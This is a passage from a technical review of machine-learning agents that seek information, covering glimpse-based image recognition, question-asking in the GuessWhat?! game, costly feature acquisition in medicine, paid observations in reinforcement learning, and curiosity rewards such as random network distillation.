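Without the overview, the agent did slightly worse than Gregor and colleagues' window with a similar amount of information, so its advantage in the table depends on the overview. The older models had overviews too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. RAM's widest patch spanned 96 of the canvas's 100 pixels, and Gregor and colleagues' window could widen to take in the whole image. But neither model was designed to limit how much information it used, and Bachman and colleagues admit in a footnote that this biases the comparison in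 their favour. They also left out the intrinsic reward in this task, so the digit results don't show whether it helps.

The second task required some reasoning about what the agent found. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contained three coloured shapes, and the agent had to judge a statement such as "the blue triangle is above the yellow diamond". False statements differed from true ones only in the relation or in one property of one shape. With 20 queries, which revealed 8% of the image, the agent was right 96% of the time. The same agent with random queries scored 71%, and a network that saw the whole image scored 98.2%. In one sample run, the agent's confidence in the statement rose when it found a triangle near the top, then fell when it found a yellow cross where a diamond might have been. Its mistakes came from searches that missed the relevant shape.

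For the third task, Bachman and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and asked about ten attributes, such as glasses, earrings or a hat. The agent's accuracy was 83.1% after two queries and 87.1% after 20, compared with 76.5% for random queries and 88.3% for a network given the full image. In this task and the one with shapes, the agent closed about 90% of the gap between random queries and full information.

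The faces are a weaker test of inquiry than the shapes. The researchers centred the portraits and chose attributes visible in a particular part of the face, so a hat is nearly always near the top of the image. An agent could do well by memorising a few good places for each attribute, without using earlier replies. A fixed list of blocks for each attribute would have been a useful baseline, but the paper compares the agent only with random queries and the full image.

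The fourth task was Hangman. The agent had to uncover 16 consecutive characters of English text by guessing one character at a time, and each guess revealed every place where that character occurred. A correct guess earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. One baseline guessed at random, and the other guessed common characters first. The learned policy could adapt its guesses to the revealed characters and their positions, which the second baseline ignored. Bachman and colleagues plotted the share of games each policy finished within a given number of wrong guesses, showing the learned policy at three stages of training, but gave no single score. Microsoft later wrote that agents trained on these and similar games often performed at "super-human levels", but the paper by Bachman and colleagues contains no human scores.

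All four tasks are simple in ways that matter for applying the results elsewhere. The agent had fewer than 1,000 possible queries, and a given query always returned the same kind of reply. The replies contained no errors and never changed during an episode. The agent also had a perfect record of them, so the program could forbid it to repeat a query. An agent built on these assumptions would never repeat the doctor's illness test. The text game about the ghargh, which shares some authors with this work, drops one simplification because its queries can alter the world. Bachman and colleagues also state that the intrinsic reward improved performance, but none of their four sets of results compares training with and without it.

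### Looking at modern scale

Experiments on small synthetic images gave little evidence of whether the approach would work on ordinary photographs. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested it on photographs in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. Their system, AdaptiveNN, starts with a quick look at the whole scene, then chooses where to look in detail and when to stop. On seven standard image collections, it matched the accuracy of comparable networks that process everything, using between a quarter and an eighth of the computation. For recognising traffic signs in pictures taken from moving cars, it reduced computation by a factor of 28. Much as Bachman and colleagues did, they divide the expected error into two parts for training. One part improves how the network interprets its glimpses, and the other uses reinforcement learning to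 improve where it looks and when it stops.

These systems save computation. The full image is already available in the computer's memory, and processing all of it usually gives slightly better accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Hassler and colleagues' system scored 68.5% with four glimpses, while a similar network scored 70.5% with the full image.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much each half of the training contributes. A network trained and tested with random glimpses scored 63.7%. When the researchers gave this network the locations chosen by a learned policy, it scored 66.3%. Training the network and the policy together added another 2.2 points. Better locations therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain, and the rest came from training the network on the kind of glimpses that the policy selects.

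Hassler and colleagues used a greedy rule that rewarded each glimpse for the immediate fall in prediction error and ignored its effect on later glimpses. Versions that also counted later effects worked less well when the system took more glimpses than it had in training. The policy chooses from 4,096 separate locations, whereas Mnih and colleagues had earlier had trouble learning a policy over more than 25.

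### Questions in words

An agent that asks in words can choose from far more queries than one that picks blocks from a grid, and it has to phrase them so that the other party can answer them. *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game for studying this. Two players see the same photograph, which contains between 3 and 20 objects. One player, the oracle, knows which object is the target. The other asks questions that the oracle answers with yes, no or "not applicable", then picks the target from a list. More than 10,000 people took part, producing 155,280 games with an average of 5.2 questions each.

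As in 20 Questions, the best strategy is to halve the remaining candidates with each question, which is much faster than naming the objects one by one. The human players were somewhere in between, judging by how the number of questions grew with the number of objects. De Vries and colleagues suggest that some players prefer to go through the objects in turn, and that others ask an extra question to confirm a guess, which makes sense when the oracle may be wrong.

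The first artificial players consisted of three networks: one imitated the questions in the human games, one answered, and one guessed the target. Random guessing was wrong 82.9% of the time. The guesser was wrong 38.7% of the time when given human dialogues and 53.2% when given dialogues between the other two networks. The answering network was wrong more than a fifth of the time, so poor questions were not the only cause of this difference.

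Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, trained the questioner further by policy gradient. Each word, chosen from a vocabulary of about 4,900, was now an action, and the only reward was 1 if the guesser found the target. An untrained network would hardly ever have produced a sensible question, so the questioner still learned first by imitating human games. On new pictures, its success rose from 45.0% to 62.0% of the human level, which was 84.4%.

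The questions changed too. When the imitating network used its most probable wording, it often got stuck. In one game it asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row, although the answer was always no. The questioner trained by reinforcement learning asked shorter questions and stopped after an average of 4.1, although it was not penalized for asking more. Strub and colleagues think it learned to stop because unnecessary questions confused the guesser. It also asked more often about an object's category or its position in the picture, which were the questions the answering network handled best. Adapting to that network was sensible, but the researchers did not test whether the questions would suit a human partner.

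A single reward at the end gives an agent little information about which questions were good. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Asking the Difficult Questions*, therefore used three rewards. The first is for finding the target, and is larger if the agent asked fewer questions. The second is the change, after each answer, in the probability that the guesser assigns to the true target, so a question that lowers this probability receives a negative reward. This resembles Bachman and colleagues' intrinsic reward, but measures only progress towards the target, not knowledge of the whole scene. The third discourages questions whose answer would be the same for every object in the picture. Zhang and colleagues report a large improvement over earlier questioners. *What Should I Ask?* (2019) rewarded information gain in the same game and also reported better accuracy than its predecessors.

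### Asking in order to learn

In GuessWhat?!, the agent asks about the case it is trying to solve. In *Learning by Asking Questions*, Misra, Girshick and colleagues (2017) instead had a network ask questions during training, so that it could later answer other people's questions without asking any. This is closer to active learning than to information seeking, but a classical active learner only picks examples for an expert to label, while this network had to compose its questions and judge what it already knew.

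The network looked at computer-generated pictures of simple objects, proposed up to 50 questions about each and sent one to a program that knew the answer. To choose it, the network scored each question q by

Σₐ v(a | q) × (s(a) − s′(a)) ÷ s(a)

where v(a | q) is the probability it gave to answer a, s(a) is its current accuracy on questions with that answer, and s′(a) is its accuracy 20 rounds earlier. The rule prefers the kinds of question on which the network is improving fastest. As a result, the network began with colours, moved on to shapes and sizes and took up counting last, although nobody had specified this order.

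When it asked its own questions about pictures, one type of network needed only 60% as many questions to match the accuracy it reached after training on the full standard set. Choosing the questions it was least sure how to answer worked worse than choosing at random, probably because a network is also unsure about questions far beyond its ability, and a single answer to one of those teaches it little. The method still depended on people at the start, because Misra and colleagues first trained the network on 70,000 ready-made questions, a tenth of the standard set. With fewer, it learned less efficiently. Even after this training, a quarter of the network's early questions made no sense for the picture, for example because they mentioned an absent object, but this share fell to 5% as training went on.

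*Ask Before You Act* (2022) later applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents that question an oracle about their surroundings. Misra and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing questions in advance, but *Visual Curiosity* (2018) used reinforcement learning to learn how to choose them. Its agent questions an oracle about a series of images within a limited budget, and the answers train a separate visual system. The researchers reset that visual system to random values at the start of every episode, so the agent could not rely on what an earlier system had learned and had to find a way of asking that would help any untrained system.

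## How do agents learn whether another observation is worth its price?

The doctor in the earlier example knew how often each test was wrong. A system trained on past cases has to learn these error rates from data, along with which test to order next and when to stop. The basic form of this problem is *classification with costly features*, a kind of active feature acquisition. Each feature, such as a test result or a sensor reading, has a price, and the agent may stop and name a class at any time.

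### One reward for cost and accuracy

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2017), in *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat each case as an episode with three possible rewards:

- −λ × c(f) for buying feature f, where c(f) is its price
- 0 for naming the right class
- −1 for naming a wrong one

The developer chooses the weight λ. On average, the total reward is minus the chance of an error, minus λ times the amount spent, so λ fixes how much accuracy a dollar has to buy. If the doctor's illness test costs $50 and each repeat counts as a new feature, the earlier results on stopping give these policies:

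| λ per dollar | Penalty for a test | Best policy | Accuracy | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | Guess at once | 50% | $0 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | Take one test | 80% | $50 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | Test until one illness leads by two results | 94% | Just under $150 |

Janisch and colleagues' agent learns its policy by *deep Q-learning*. A neural network estimates, for every action, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. The network receives the feature values bought so far, with zeros for the rest. It also receives a list of which features the agent has bought, since a real value may be zero. After the agent buys a feature, training moves the estimate for that purchase towards −λ × c(f) plus the highest estimate in the new situation. The estimate for a purchase therefore includes the benefit of later purchases. The agent stops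 when naming a class has a higher estimate than any purchase, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

Janisch and colleagues tried this on MiniBooNE, a collection of particle-physics events with 50 measurements each. The agent classified 40% of the events with fewer than 15 measurements. It could also acquire all the remaining measurements and pass the event to a separate classifier, which it did for about 19% of the other events. On a collection of forest data, the agent did better without this option. The separate classifier was 99.5% accurate on the training cases but much less reliable on new ones, so the agent had learned to rely on it too much.

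### Estimating information gain directly

Q-learning has to work out which observations led to a good final result. A greedy agent avoids this by always observing the feature with the highest expected information gain about the class. But computing this gain requires the probability of every possible test result given the results so far, and nobody has these probabilities for real patients.

*EDDI* (2018) uses a generative network that learns to fill in the missing parts of a record. For each feature the agent hasn't observed, the network draws values that are plausible given the known ones. The agent uses these values to estimate how much information the feature would provide about the target, then observes the feature with the highest estimate.

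In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023) train a network to choose which feature to observe next without simulating values. During training, their program hides part of a complete record, reveals the feature the network chooses, and measures the error of a second network's prediction from the visible features, including the new one. They prove that if both networks reach the lowest possible average error, the first always chooses the feature with the highest expected information gain.

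They compared the methods on three emergency-medicine tasks and on MiniBooNE. The scores below are averages over budgets of 1 to 10 features. A score is the percentage chance that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Task | Covert and colleagues | Generative method based on *EDDI* | Reinforcement learning | Best fixed set |
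|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a breathing tube | 84.5 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 83.1 |
| Response to fluids | 86.6 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Risk of bleeding | 72.6 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 71.3 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.5 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 92.8 |

A fixed set of features, the same for every case, beat both of the older adaptive methods on all four tasks. An adaptive agent has to make predictions from many different combinations of features, and it can lose more accuracy this way than it gains by choosing features for each case. The reinforcement learning method in the table is Opportunistic Learning, which rewards reductions in uncertainty, so these figures aren't a direct test of Janisch and colleagues' approach. In *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) tested a later version of that approach on medical data and found that it was also less accurate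 than their greedy method.

Covert and colleagues' network picks the best feature without estimating how much it will help, so it provides no basis for deciding when to stop. Gadgil and colleagues train a network to predict how far the prediction error will fall when the agent reveals each feature. A single fall depends partly on chance and can be negative, but with an accurate classifier the average fall equals the expected information gain. Their agent picks the feature with the highest estimated gain per unit of cost, and stops when the best ratio is below λ. Since λ plays no part in training, a hospital could change it without retraining the network, whereas Janisch and colleagues' agent must be retrained for each value. The drawback is that λ now weighs cost against information rather than against accuracy.

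Gadgil and colleagues also proved that an average budget across cases allows at least as much accuracy as the same budget for each case. For instance, a doctor can skip tests for a patient whose condition no test will settle and spend the money on another patient. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) warns that a method with an average budget may therefore look better only because it uses more of that budget on hard cases. The benefit of flexible stopping can also be very small. In *Measure Less, Know More* (2026), an agent that learned when to stop on the MiniBooNE dataset used 9.86 features on average and was 86.06% accurate, compared with 86.11% for the same method with exactly ten.

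### Does planning ahead pay?

Greedy agents can miss tests that are useful only together, like the two blood markers. In an example from *Learning-To-Measure* (2025), a chest X-ray is informative only after an electrocardiogram. Prices can make this problem worse, because the agent may never buy the first test. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) studies a greedy rule that subtracts λ times the price from each test's expected gain and stops when none of the differences is positive. It also describes a common failure called *baseline collapse*, in which methods that penalise cost buy no tests. Buying none is sensible only if no combination of tests is worth its price.

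*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an artificial problem that tests planning. Each case has five blocks of ten features, only one of which contains useful information, and a separate *context feature* that identifies the useful block. The context feature reveals nothing about the class on its own, so a greedy agent has no reason to observe it. Without noise, a greedy agent needs 8.9 features on average to be certain of the class, while the best policy observes the context feature first and needs 3.25. Of the two reinforcement learning agents whose choices were plotted, Opportunistic Learning observed the context feature consistently, though not always first, and the other never observed it.

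On the other datasets, most of them real, Schütz and colleagues found that greedy methods were often among the best, while many reinforcement learning methods gave widely varying results from run to run. A fixed set of observations was among the best options for predicting diabetes and for predicting deaths in intensive care. The generative method from *EDDI* was not far behind the newer greedy methods, unlike in Covert and colleagues' comparison. Schütz and colleagues suggest that different data or better tuning may explain the difference. Planning helped on some datasets, where the most successful planner searched ahead without reinforcement learning.

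Newer methods try to get the benefits of planning with an easier learning problem. *Information Templates* (Huang, Dinh and Oliva, 2025) learns a small library of sets of features that are informative together, and uses it to guide each purchase. It reports better predictions than earlier methods at a lower total cost. An agent that considers the X-ray and electrocardiogram as a set can recognize their joint value without learning it from thousands of episodes.

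### Paying to see a changing state

The cases so far stayed the same while the agent investigated, but a patient in intensive care changes from hour to hour, partly because of the treatment, so yesterday's blood test may be out of date. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) models this as a special kind of POMDP. At each step, the agent chooses an action, such as a treatment, and whether to observe. If it accepts the penalty for observing, it sees the whole state without error. Otherwise it sees nothing and has to rely on its belief about the state.

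The *observe-then-plan* method begins with a period in which the agent pays to observe at every step. The agent counts what follows each action to estimate how likely each change of state is and which rewards to expect. Observing doesn't affect the patient in this model, so the same probabilities apply when the agent isn't observing. A planning program then uses them to decide when an observation is worth its price.

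Nam and colleagues tested observe-then-plan on a simulated sepsis patient with 720 possible states and three treatments that could each be on or off. An episode lasted at most five steps, and each observation reduced the reward by 0.1. Observe-then-plan earned an average reward of 0.754, compared with 0.492 for an agent that always observed and 0.593 for a general method for POMDPs. Only observe-then-plan beat the 0.693 earned by just keeping the patient alive and in hospital for all five steps.

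The researchers also proved an upper limit on how many episodes the method needs to learn a nearly optimal policy. The limit grows with the fifth power of the number of states, which is about 190 trillion for the experiment's 720 states. The experiment used 1,000 episodes for learning, so the guarantee does not cover its success.

### Act, then measure

Planning under uncertainty is slow, so *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) proposes a shortcut. The agent first chooses its action as if it will know the exact state from the next step onwards. To do this, it averages each action's value over the states it might be in, weighted by how likely it believes each state is. These values are much easier to compute because they assume that the state is fully visible. The agent then decides whether observing the resulting state is worth the price.

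The second decision depends on the *measuring value*, which is the value of information for the next decision and those after it, minus the price c of observing:

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s) × [ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a_b) ]

Here b′ is the belief the agent expects to hold after action a, and Q(s, a′) is the value of taking action a′ in state s. The action a_b is the best choice if the agent doesn't observe, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed term is how much the agent would lose in state s by acting without observing. The agent observes when MV is at least zero.

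Suppose the next state will be A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and each state has one action that earns 1 while the other earns 0. Without observing the state, the agent takes the action suited to A and earns 0.8 on average. If it observes the state, it always earns 1, before subtracting the price of the observation. With no discount, the observation is therefore worth buying at any price up to 0.2.

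For an agent that knows how its world works, Krale and colleagues proved that the shortcut loses at most

Σₜ γᵗ c

compared with the best policy. This is the discounted cost of observing at every step. If observations were free, the best agent would always look, and no paying agent could earn more than that. An agent that takes the same actions and pays for every look falls short of it by exactly the cost of the looks. Act-then-measure chooses its actions in the same way and its observations at least as well, so it can't do worse.

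The loss can reach this limit. Suppose one action leads to a state where the agent no longer needs to observe, and another yields very slightly more reward but only if the agent observes at every later step. The shortcut chooses the second action because it ignores the price of those later observations.

Krale and colleagues tested a learning version of the rule on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each observation carried a penalty of 0.05. When each move had an even chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, the simplest version scored 0.75 after penalties and made 2.65 observations per episode. Observe-then-plan scored 0.40. An earlier method, AMRL-Q, scored 0.41 and never observed after training. AMRL-Q updates its estimates for acting with and without an observation from the same outcome,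 then subtracts the penalty from the estimate for observing, so that estimate always ends up lower.

The guarantee is of little use on this grid. With the experiment's discount of 0.95, the upper bound on the loss in a long episode approaches 1, the entire reward for reaching the goal. The rule's reward also fell quickly on larger grids, although it still did better than AMRL-Q.

Both methods assume that observing changes only what the agent knows. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) lets a measurement also affect later states, so the agent has to weigh the information against possible harm to the patient as well as the price.

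### Tests that nobody ordered

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that having an agent experiment on sepsis patients could be unethical, and suggest that it learn from past treatment instead. But hospital records contain only the results of tests that someone ordered, so during training developers usually restrict the agent to the tests each patient had.

*Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows how missing test results in the training data can mislead an agent that plans ahead. In its simplest example, an initial test shows which of two other tests will reveal the correct diagnosis. The agent can afford either two of these three tests or one expensive test that is right 75% of the time. The best plan is to take the initial test and then the one it indicates, which is always right. But if that second result is missing from a share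 p of the records, the agent can only guess in those cases, and the plan's accuracy in training is 1 − p/2. When more than half are missing, the expensive test looks better, and more records of the same kind don't correct the mistake. An agent that looks only one test ahead doesn't have this problem if results are missing at random, because random gaps don't change the average benefit of the next test.

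Training only on complete records would fix the error, but few records are complete. If there are 20 tests and each result has a 30% chance of being missing, only about 8 records in 10,000 contain every result. The alternative is to fill in the missing results with a generative model similar to the one in *EDDI*. To learn about sequences of five tests, such a model needs only records that contain those five results, which is 17% of records in this example.

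Rezvan and colleagues deleted 70% of the results from eight data collections and retrained six methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.092 for Opportunistic Learning and by 0.059 for Covert and colleagues' method. Covert's method is greedy, but it trains on the sequences of tests that its own policy chooses, and long sequences are rarely complete. The score for Gadgil and colleagues' method fell by only 0.002, but it was already lower, since even with complete data the method scored below a well-chosen fixed set of features. Filling in the missing results often recovered part of the loss. In some cases it made performance worse, because it restored unhelpful features that the deletions had removed.

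These experiments probably understate the difficulty in a hospital. Rezvan and colleagues trained the classifier before deleting any data, so their figures exclude any harm that missing data would do to the classifier itself. Their theory also assumes that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with the patient, although they simulated other patterns of missing data too. Doctors tend to order a test when they already suspect something, so the recorded results may come mostly from sicker patients. Even a greedy agent could then misjudge what the test would show in everyone else.

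## Does rewarding curiosity teach an agent to seek information?

An agent that learns from rewards must sometimes succeed at its task, or it has nothing to learn from. Success is rare at first in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and deadly obstacles. A player who presses buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018).

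An *intrinsic reward*, which the agent receives for novelty, surprise or learning whatever the task, gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Training usually adds this to the task's own reward:

r = r_task + λ × r_int

The weight λ sets how much curiosity counts. Bachman and colleagues used this kind of reward for predicting a scene. Other researchers have rewarded agents for prediction errors, for improvements in prediction, for information about how the world works, for reaching rarely visited states, and for failing to predict a random network's output.

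All of these rewards can make an agent explore. Most do less to teach it to gather the information it needs before each answer, because they measure what is new to the agent over its whole training rather than what it still doesn't know about the current case.

### Rewarding prediction errors

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a model of its world and rewarding it whenever the model predicted badly. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, trace later work on artificial curiosity back to this idea. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, its reward is the surprise

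r_int = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

where p is the probability that the model gave to s′. An outcome with a predicted probability of one eighth earns 3 bits. As the model gets better at predicting one part of the world, the reward there shrinks, and the agent does better to go elsewhere.

The method runs into trouble when the agent sees through a camera. Leaves moving in a breeze are almost impossible to predict pixel by pixel, so the error stays high although the leaves don't matter to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore measured the error in *features*, a few hundred numbers that a network computes from each image. They trained this network to work out, from the features of two successive images, which action the agent took between them. The leaves give no clue to the action, so the network has no incentive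 to record them. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. If φ(s′) stands for the actual features and φ̂(s′) for the predicted ones, the reward is

r_int = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curious agent in a nine-room Doom maze, where the game's only reward was 1 point for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. Starting 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the curious agent always learned to find it, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs. A version that predicted pixels instead of features succeeded only from the nearer start. When the researchers filled 40% of the view with white noise, the feature-predicting agent still got a perfect score from the nearer start, but the pixel-predicting agent did much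 worse than it had without the noise.

An agent trained on Super Mario Bros with no reward from the game got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the level, but it could not cross a pit that required 15 to 20 precise key presses. On the third level, more training on curiosity alone cut the average distance a previously trained agent covered from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point and already knew the level up to that point, so it had almost no reward left to learn from.

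### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors has a flaw, which researchers usually illustrate with a television showing white noise. The next picture is unpredictable, so the agent can earn reward forever by watching.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise and can flip a fair coin, but doesn't know that the coin is fair. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so it predicts heads with a probability of one half. The surprise on the first flip is 1 bit, whichever side comes up. As long as heads and tails stay balanced, the prediction stays close to one half, and the agent keeps receiving about 1 bit of reward per flip.

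Very little of this surprise is information. Most of it is noise, which the earlier formula for expected information gain subtracts. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the same relation for surprise as a reward:

expected surprise = I(s′; θ | h) + H(s′ | h, θ)

Here θ is the coin's bias, h is the history so far, I is the expected information gain about the bias and H is the noise. For the first flip, the noise averages 0.72 bits over all possible biases, so the flip yields 0.28 bits of information. After 100 balanced flips, the agent is fairly sure that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The noise is then 0.993 bits, and the next flip yields 0.007 bits of information. Over the 100 flips, the agent collects about 100 bits of surprise but learns about 2.3 bits about the coin.

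Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

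*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a noisy television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The television also distracted agents that used Pathak and colleagues' features, which leave out whatever the agent can't influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the agent can influence the picture by changing the channel.

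### Rewarding what the agent learns

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in a second paper of 1991, which was to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the model's predictions, instead of the error. One version compares how well the model predicts an outcome before and after learning from it:

r_int = log₂ p(s′ | s, a, θ_new) − log₂ p(s′ | s, a, θ_old)

In this formula, θ_old and θ_new are the model's parameters before and after the update. If the first flip comes up heads, the agent raises its probability of heads from one half to two thirds and earns log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. After 100 balanced flips, the agent earns only 0.014 bits for another head, so it has little reason to keep flipping the coin.

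Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, rewarded information gain about the agent's model directly. They used a *Bayesian neural network*, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. The reward is the distance between the distributions before and after the new observation:

r_int = KL( p(θ | h, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in bits, how far the observation shifts the agent's belief. Its average over the possible observations is the expected information gain.

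*VASE* (2019) reports that this method did significantly better than simpler exploration rules on various simulated control tasks with rare rewards, but trained slowly because every reward required extra computation through the Bayesian network. Pathak and colleagues cite another study's results for their Doom maze from the nearer start, where adding this reward to a standard algorithm raised the average score from 26% to 46%. Their own method scored 100%, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is rough.

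For years, the main argument against rewarding learning was that it took too much computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues found such methods hard to scale. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a way that takes less computation. They train a sequence model on many random episodes until it can predict the next observation from the history alone, then freeze it, so that scoring observations requires no further training. They score an observation by how much better the model predicts the rest of the episode with that observation in its history than with it masked.

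One test of the method was Mastermind, where a player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and learns after each guess how many pegs were right. In the standard game, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents rewarded for learning. In a noisy version, the game replaced any peg of one particular colour with a random one before working out the feedback. Agents rewarded for surprise then did worse than random guessing, while agents rewarded for learning still did well. The results were similar in a game of stones and potions, and in a task where the agent had to estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements. In the function task, the estimates of the agent rewarded for surprise got steadily worse during training even as its reward went up.

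In all three tasks, the result of an action depended only on the action and the hidden facts. In most games and in real life, results are partly random and also depend on the current situation. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that under those conditions, no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every case.

### Rewarding novelty

A simpler approach is to count visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of N(s) times, including this one, the reward is

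r_int = 1 ÷ √N(s)

This fails with camera images, since the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates the probability of an image before and after training on it once. If the estimates are ρ and ρ′, the pseudo-count is

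N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ)

For real counts, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), and the formula would return N. An image the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. The method also connects novelty with learning, because a large jump from ρ to ρ′ means the model learned a lot from the image. An agent with this reward explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a record at the time.

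Burda and colleagues' *random network distillation* avoids estimating probabilities. It uses a network f with random parameters that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to copy its output on everything the agent sees. The reward for observation o is the copying error:

r_int = ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖²

The second network's error in copying f is small for observations similar to those in training and large for unfamiliar ones. The output of f is arbitrary but always the same for the same observation, so the second network can in principle learn it perfectly. A coin has only two faces, so once the network has learned to copy f on both, the agent gets no further reward for flipping it.

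With this reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than the human average of 4,753, and often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even without reward from the game, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. On Pitfall!, however, the agent found no positive rewards, and on Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571.

These families of reward give different results on the coin and the television. The last column shows what should happen in principle.

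| Reward | First flip | Flip after 100 balanced flips | White-noise television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 1 bit | Distracts the agent for ever |
| Learning progress | 0.415 bits | 0.014 bits | Loses its appeal |
| Information gain about the model | 0.279 bits | 0.007 bits | Loses its appeal |
| Visit count | 1 | 0.14 | Distracts the agent, since every picture is new |
| Random network distillation | High | Near zero | Loses its appeal, perhaps slowly |

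The last conclusion is the least certain, because the second network may need a great many noisy pictures before it can copy f accurately on new ones. Until then, the television would keep attracting the agent.

### Lifetime novelty and novelty within an episode

Burda and colleagues' network retains what it learns across episodes, so the agent earns almost no reward in later episodes for a room it explored thoroughly in early ones. This is *lifetime* novelty, which many papers call global novelty. *Within-episode* novelty is measured afresh in every episode, so the agent can earn the reward again for looking around the same room.

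*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared a lifetime bonus with a within-episode bonus in a game where the agent has to cross several rooms to a goal without touching lava walls. Reaching the goal was worth about 1 point. The lifetime bonus for each map position was 1/√N, where N was the number of visits to that position over all of training. The within-episode bonus was 1 for the agent's first visit to a position in the current episode and 0 after that. The study varied the number of different maps used in training.

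| Maps used in training | Lifetime bonus | Within-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

An agent that has explored the top-left corner of one map has learned nothing about the top-left corner of another. The lifetime bonus counts both corners as the same place, so it runs out before the agent has learned how to explore an unfamiliar map.

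The text game about the ghargh has the same structure, because the objects move between games. After thousands of games, walking into the kitchen earns the agent hardly any lifetime bonus, yet the kitchen may still hold the answer to the current game's question. A reward for information gain about the agent's model has the same problem. The doctor in the earlier example already knows that the illness test is right 80% of the time, so another result teaches the doctor nothing about the test, though it can still provide 0.278 bits about the patient. Lifetime novelty disappears as the agent gains experience, so of the two kinds of novelty, only the within-episode kind directly rewards the agent for looking into each new case.

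Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, make this distinction and use both kinds of information. Their agent has a limited view of two rooms, one empty and the other containing two moving particles that the agent can stop. An agent rewarded for making its observations unsurprising often stays in the empty room, which researchers call the *dark room* problem. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the current state finds the particles and watches them, but doesn't stop them, because it is rewarded only for knowing where they are. The paper's own reward also favours keeping the world from changing, and an agent trained with it stops the particles. All of these agents need a model that includes the particles, and the researchers collected the data for it by training a separate policy that was rewarded for gaining information about the model. Lifetime curiosity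 can therefore give an agent knowledge that it later uses to investigate a particular case.

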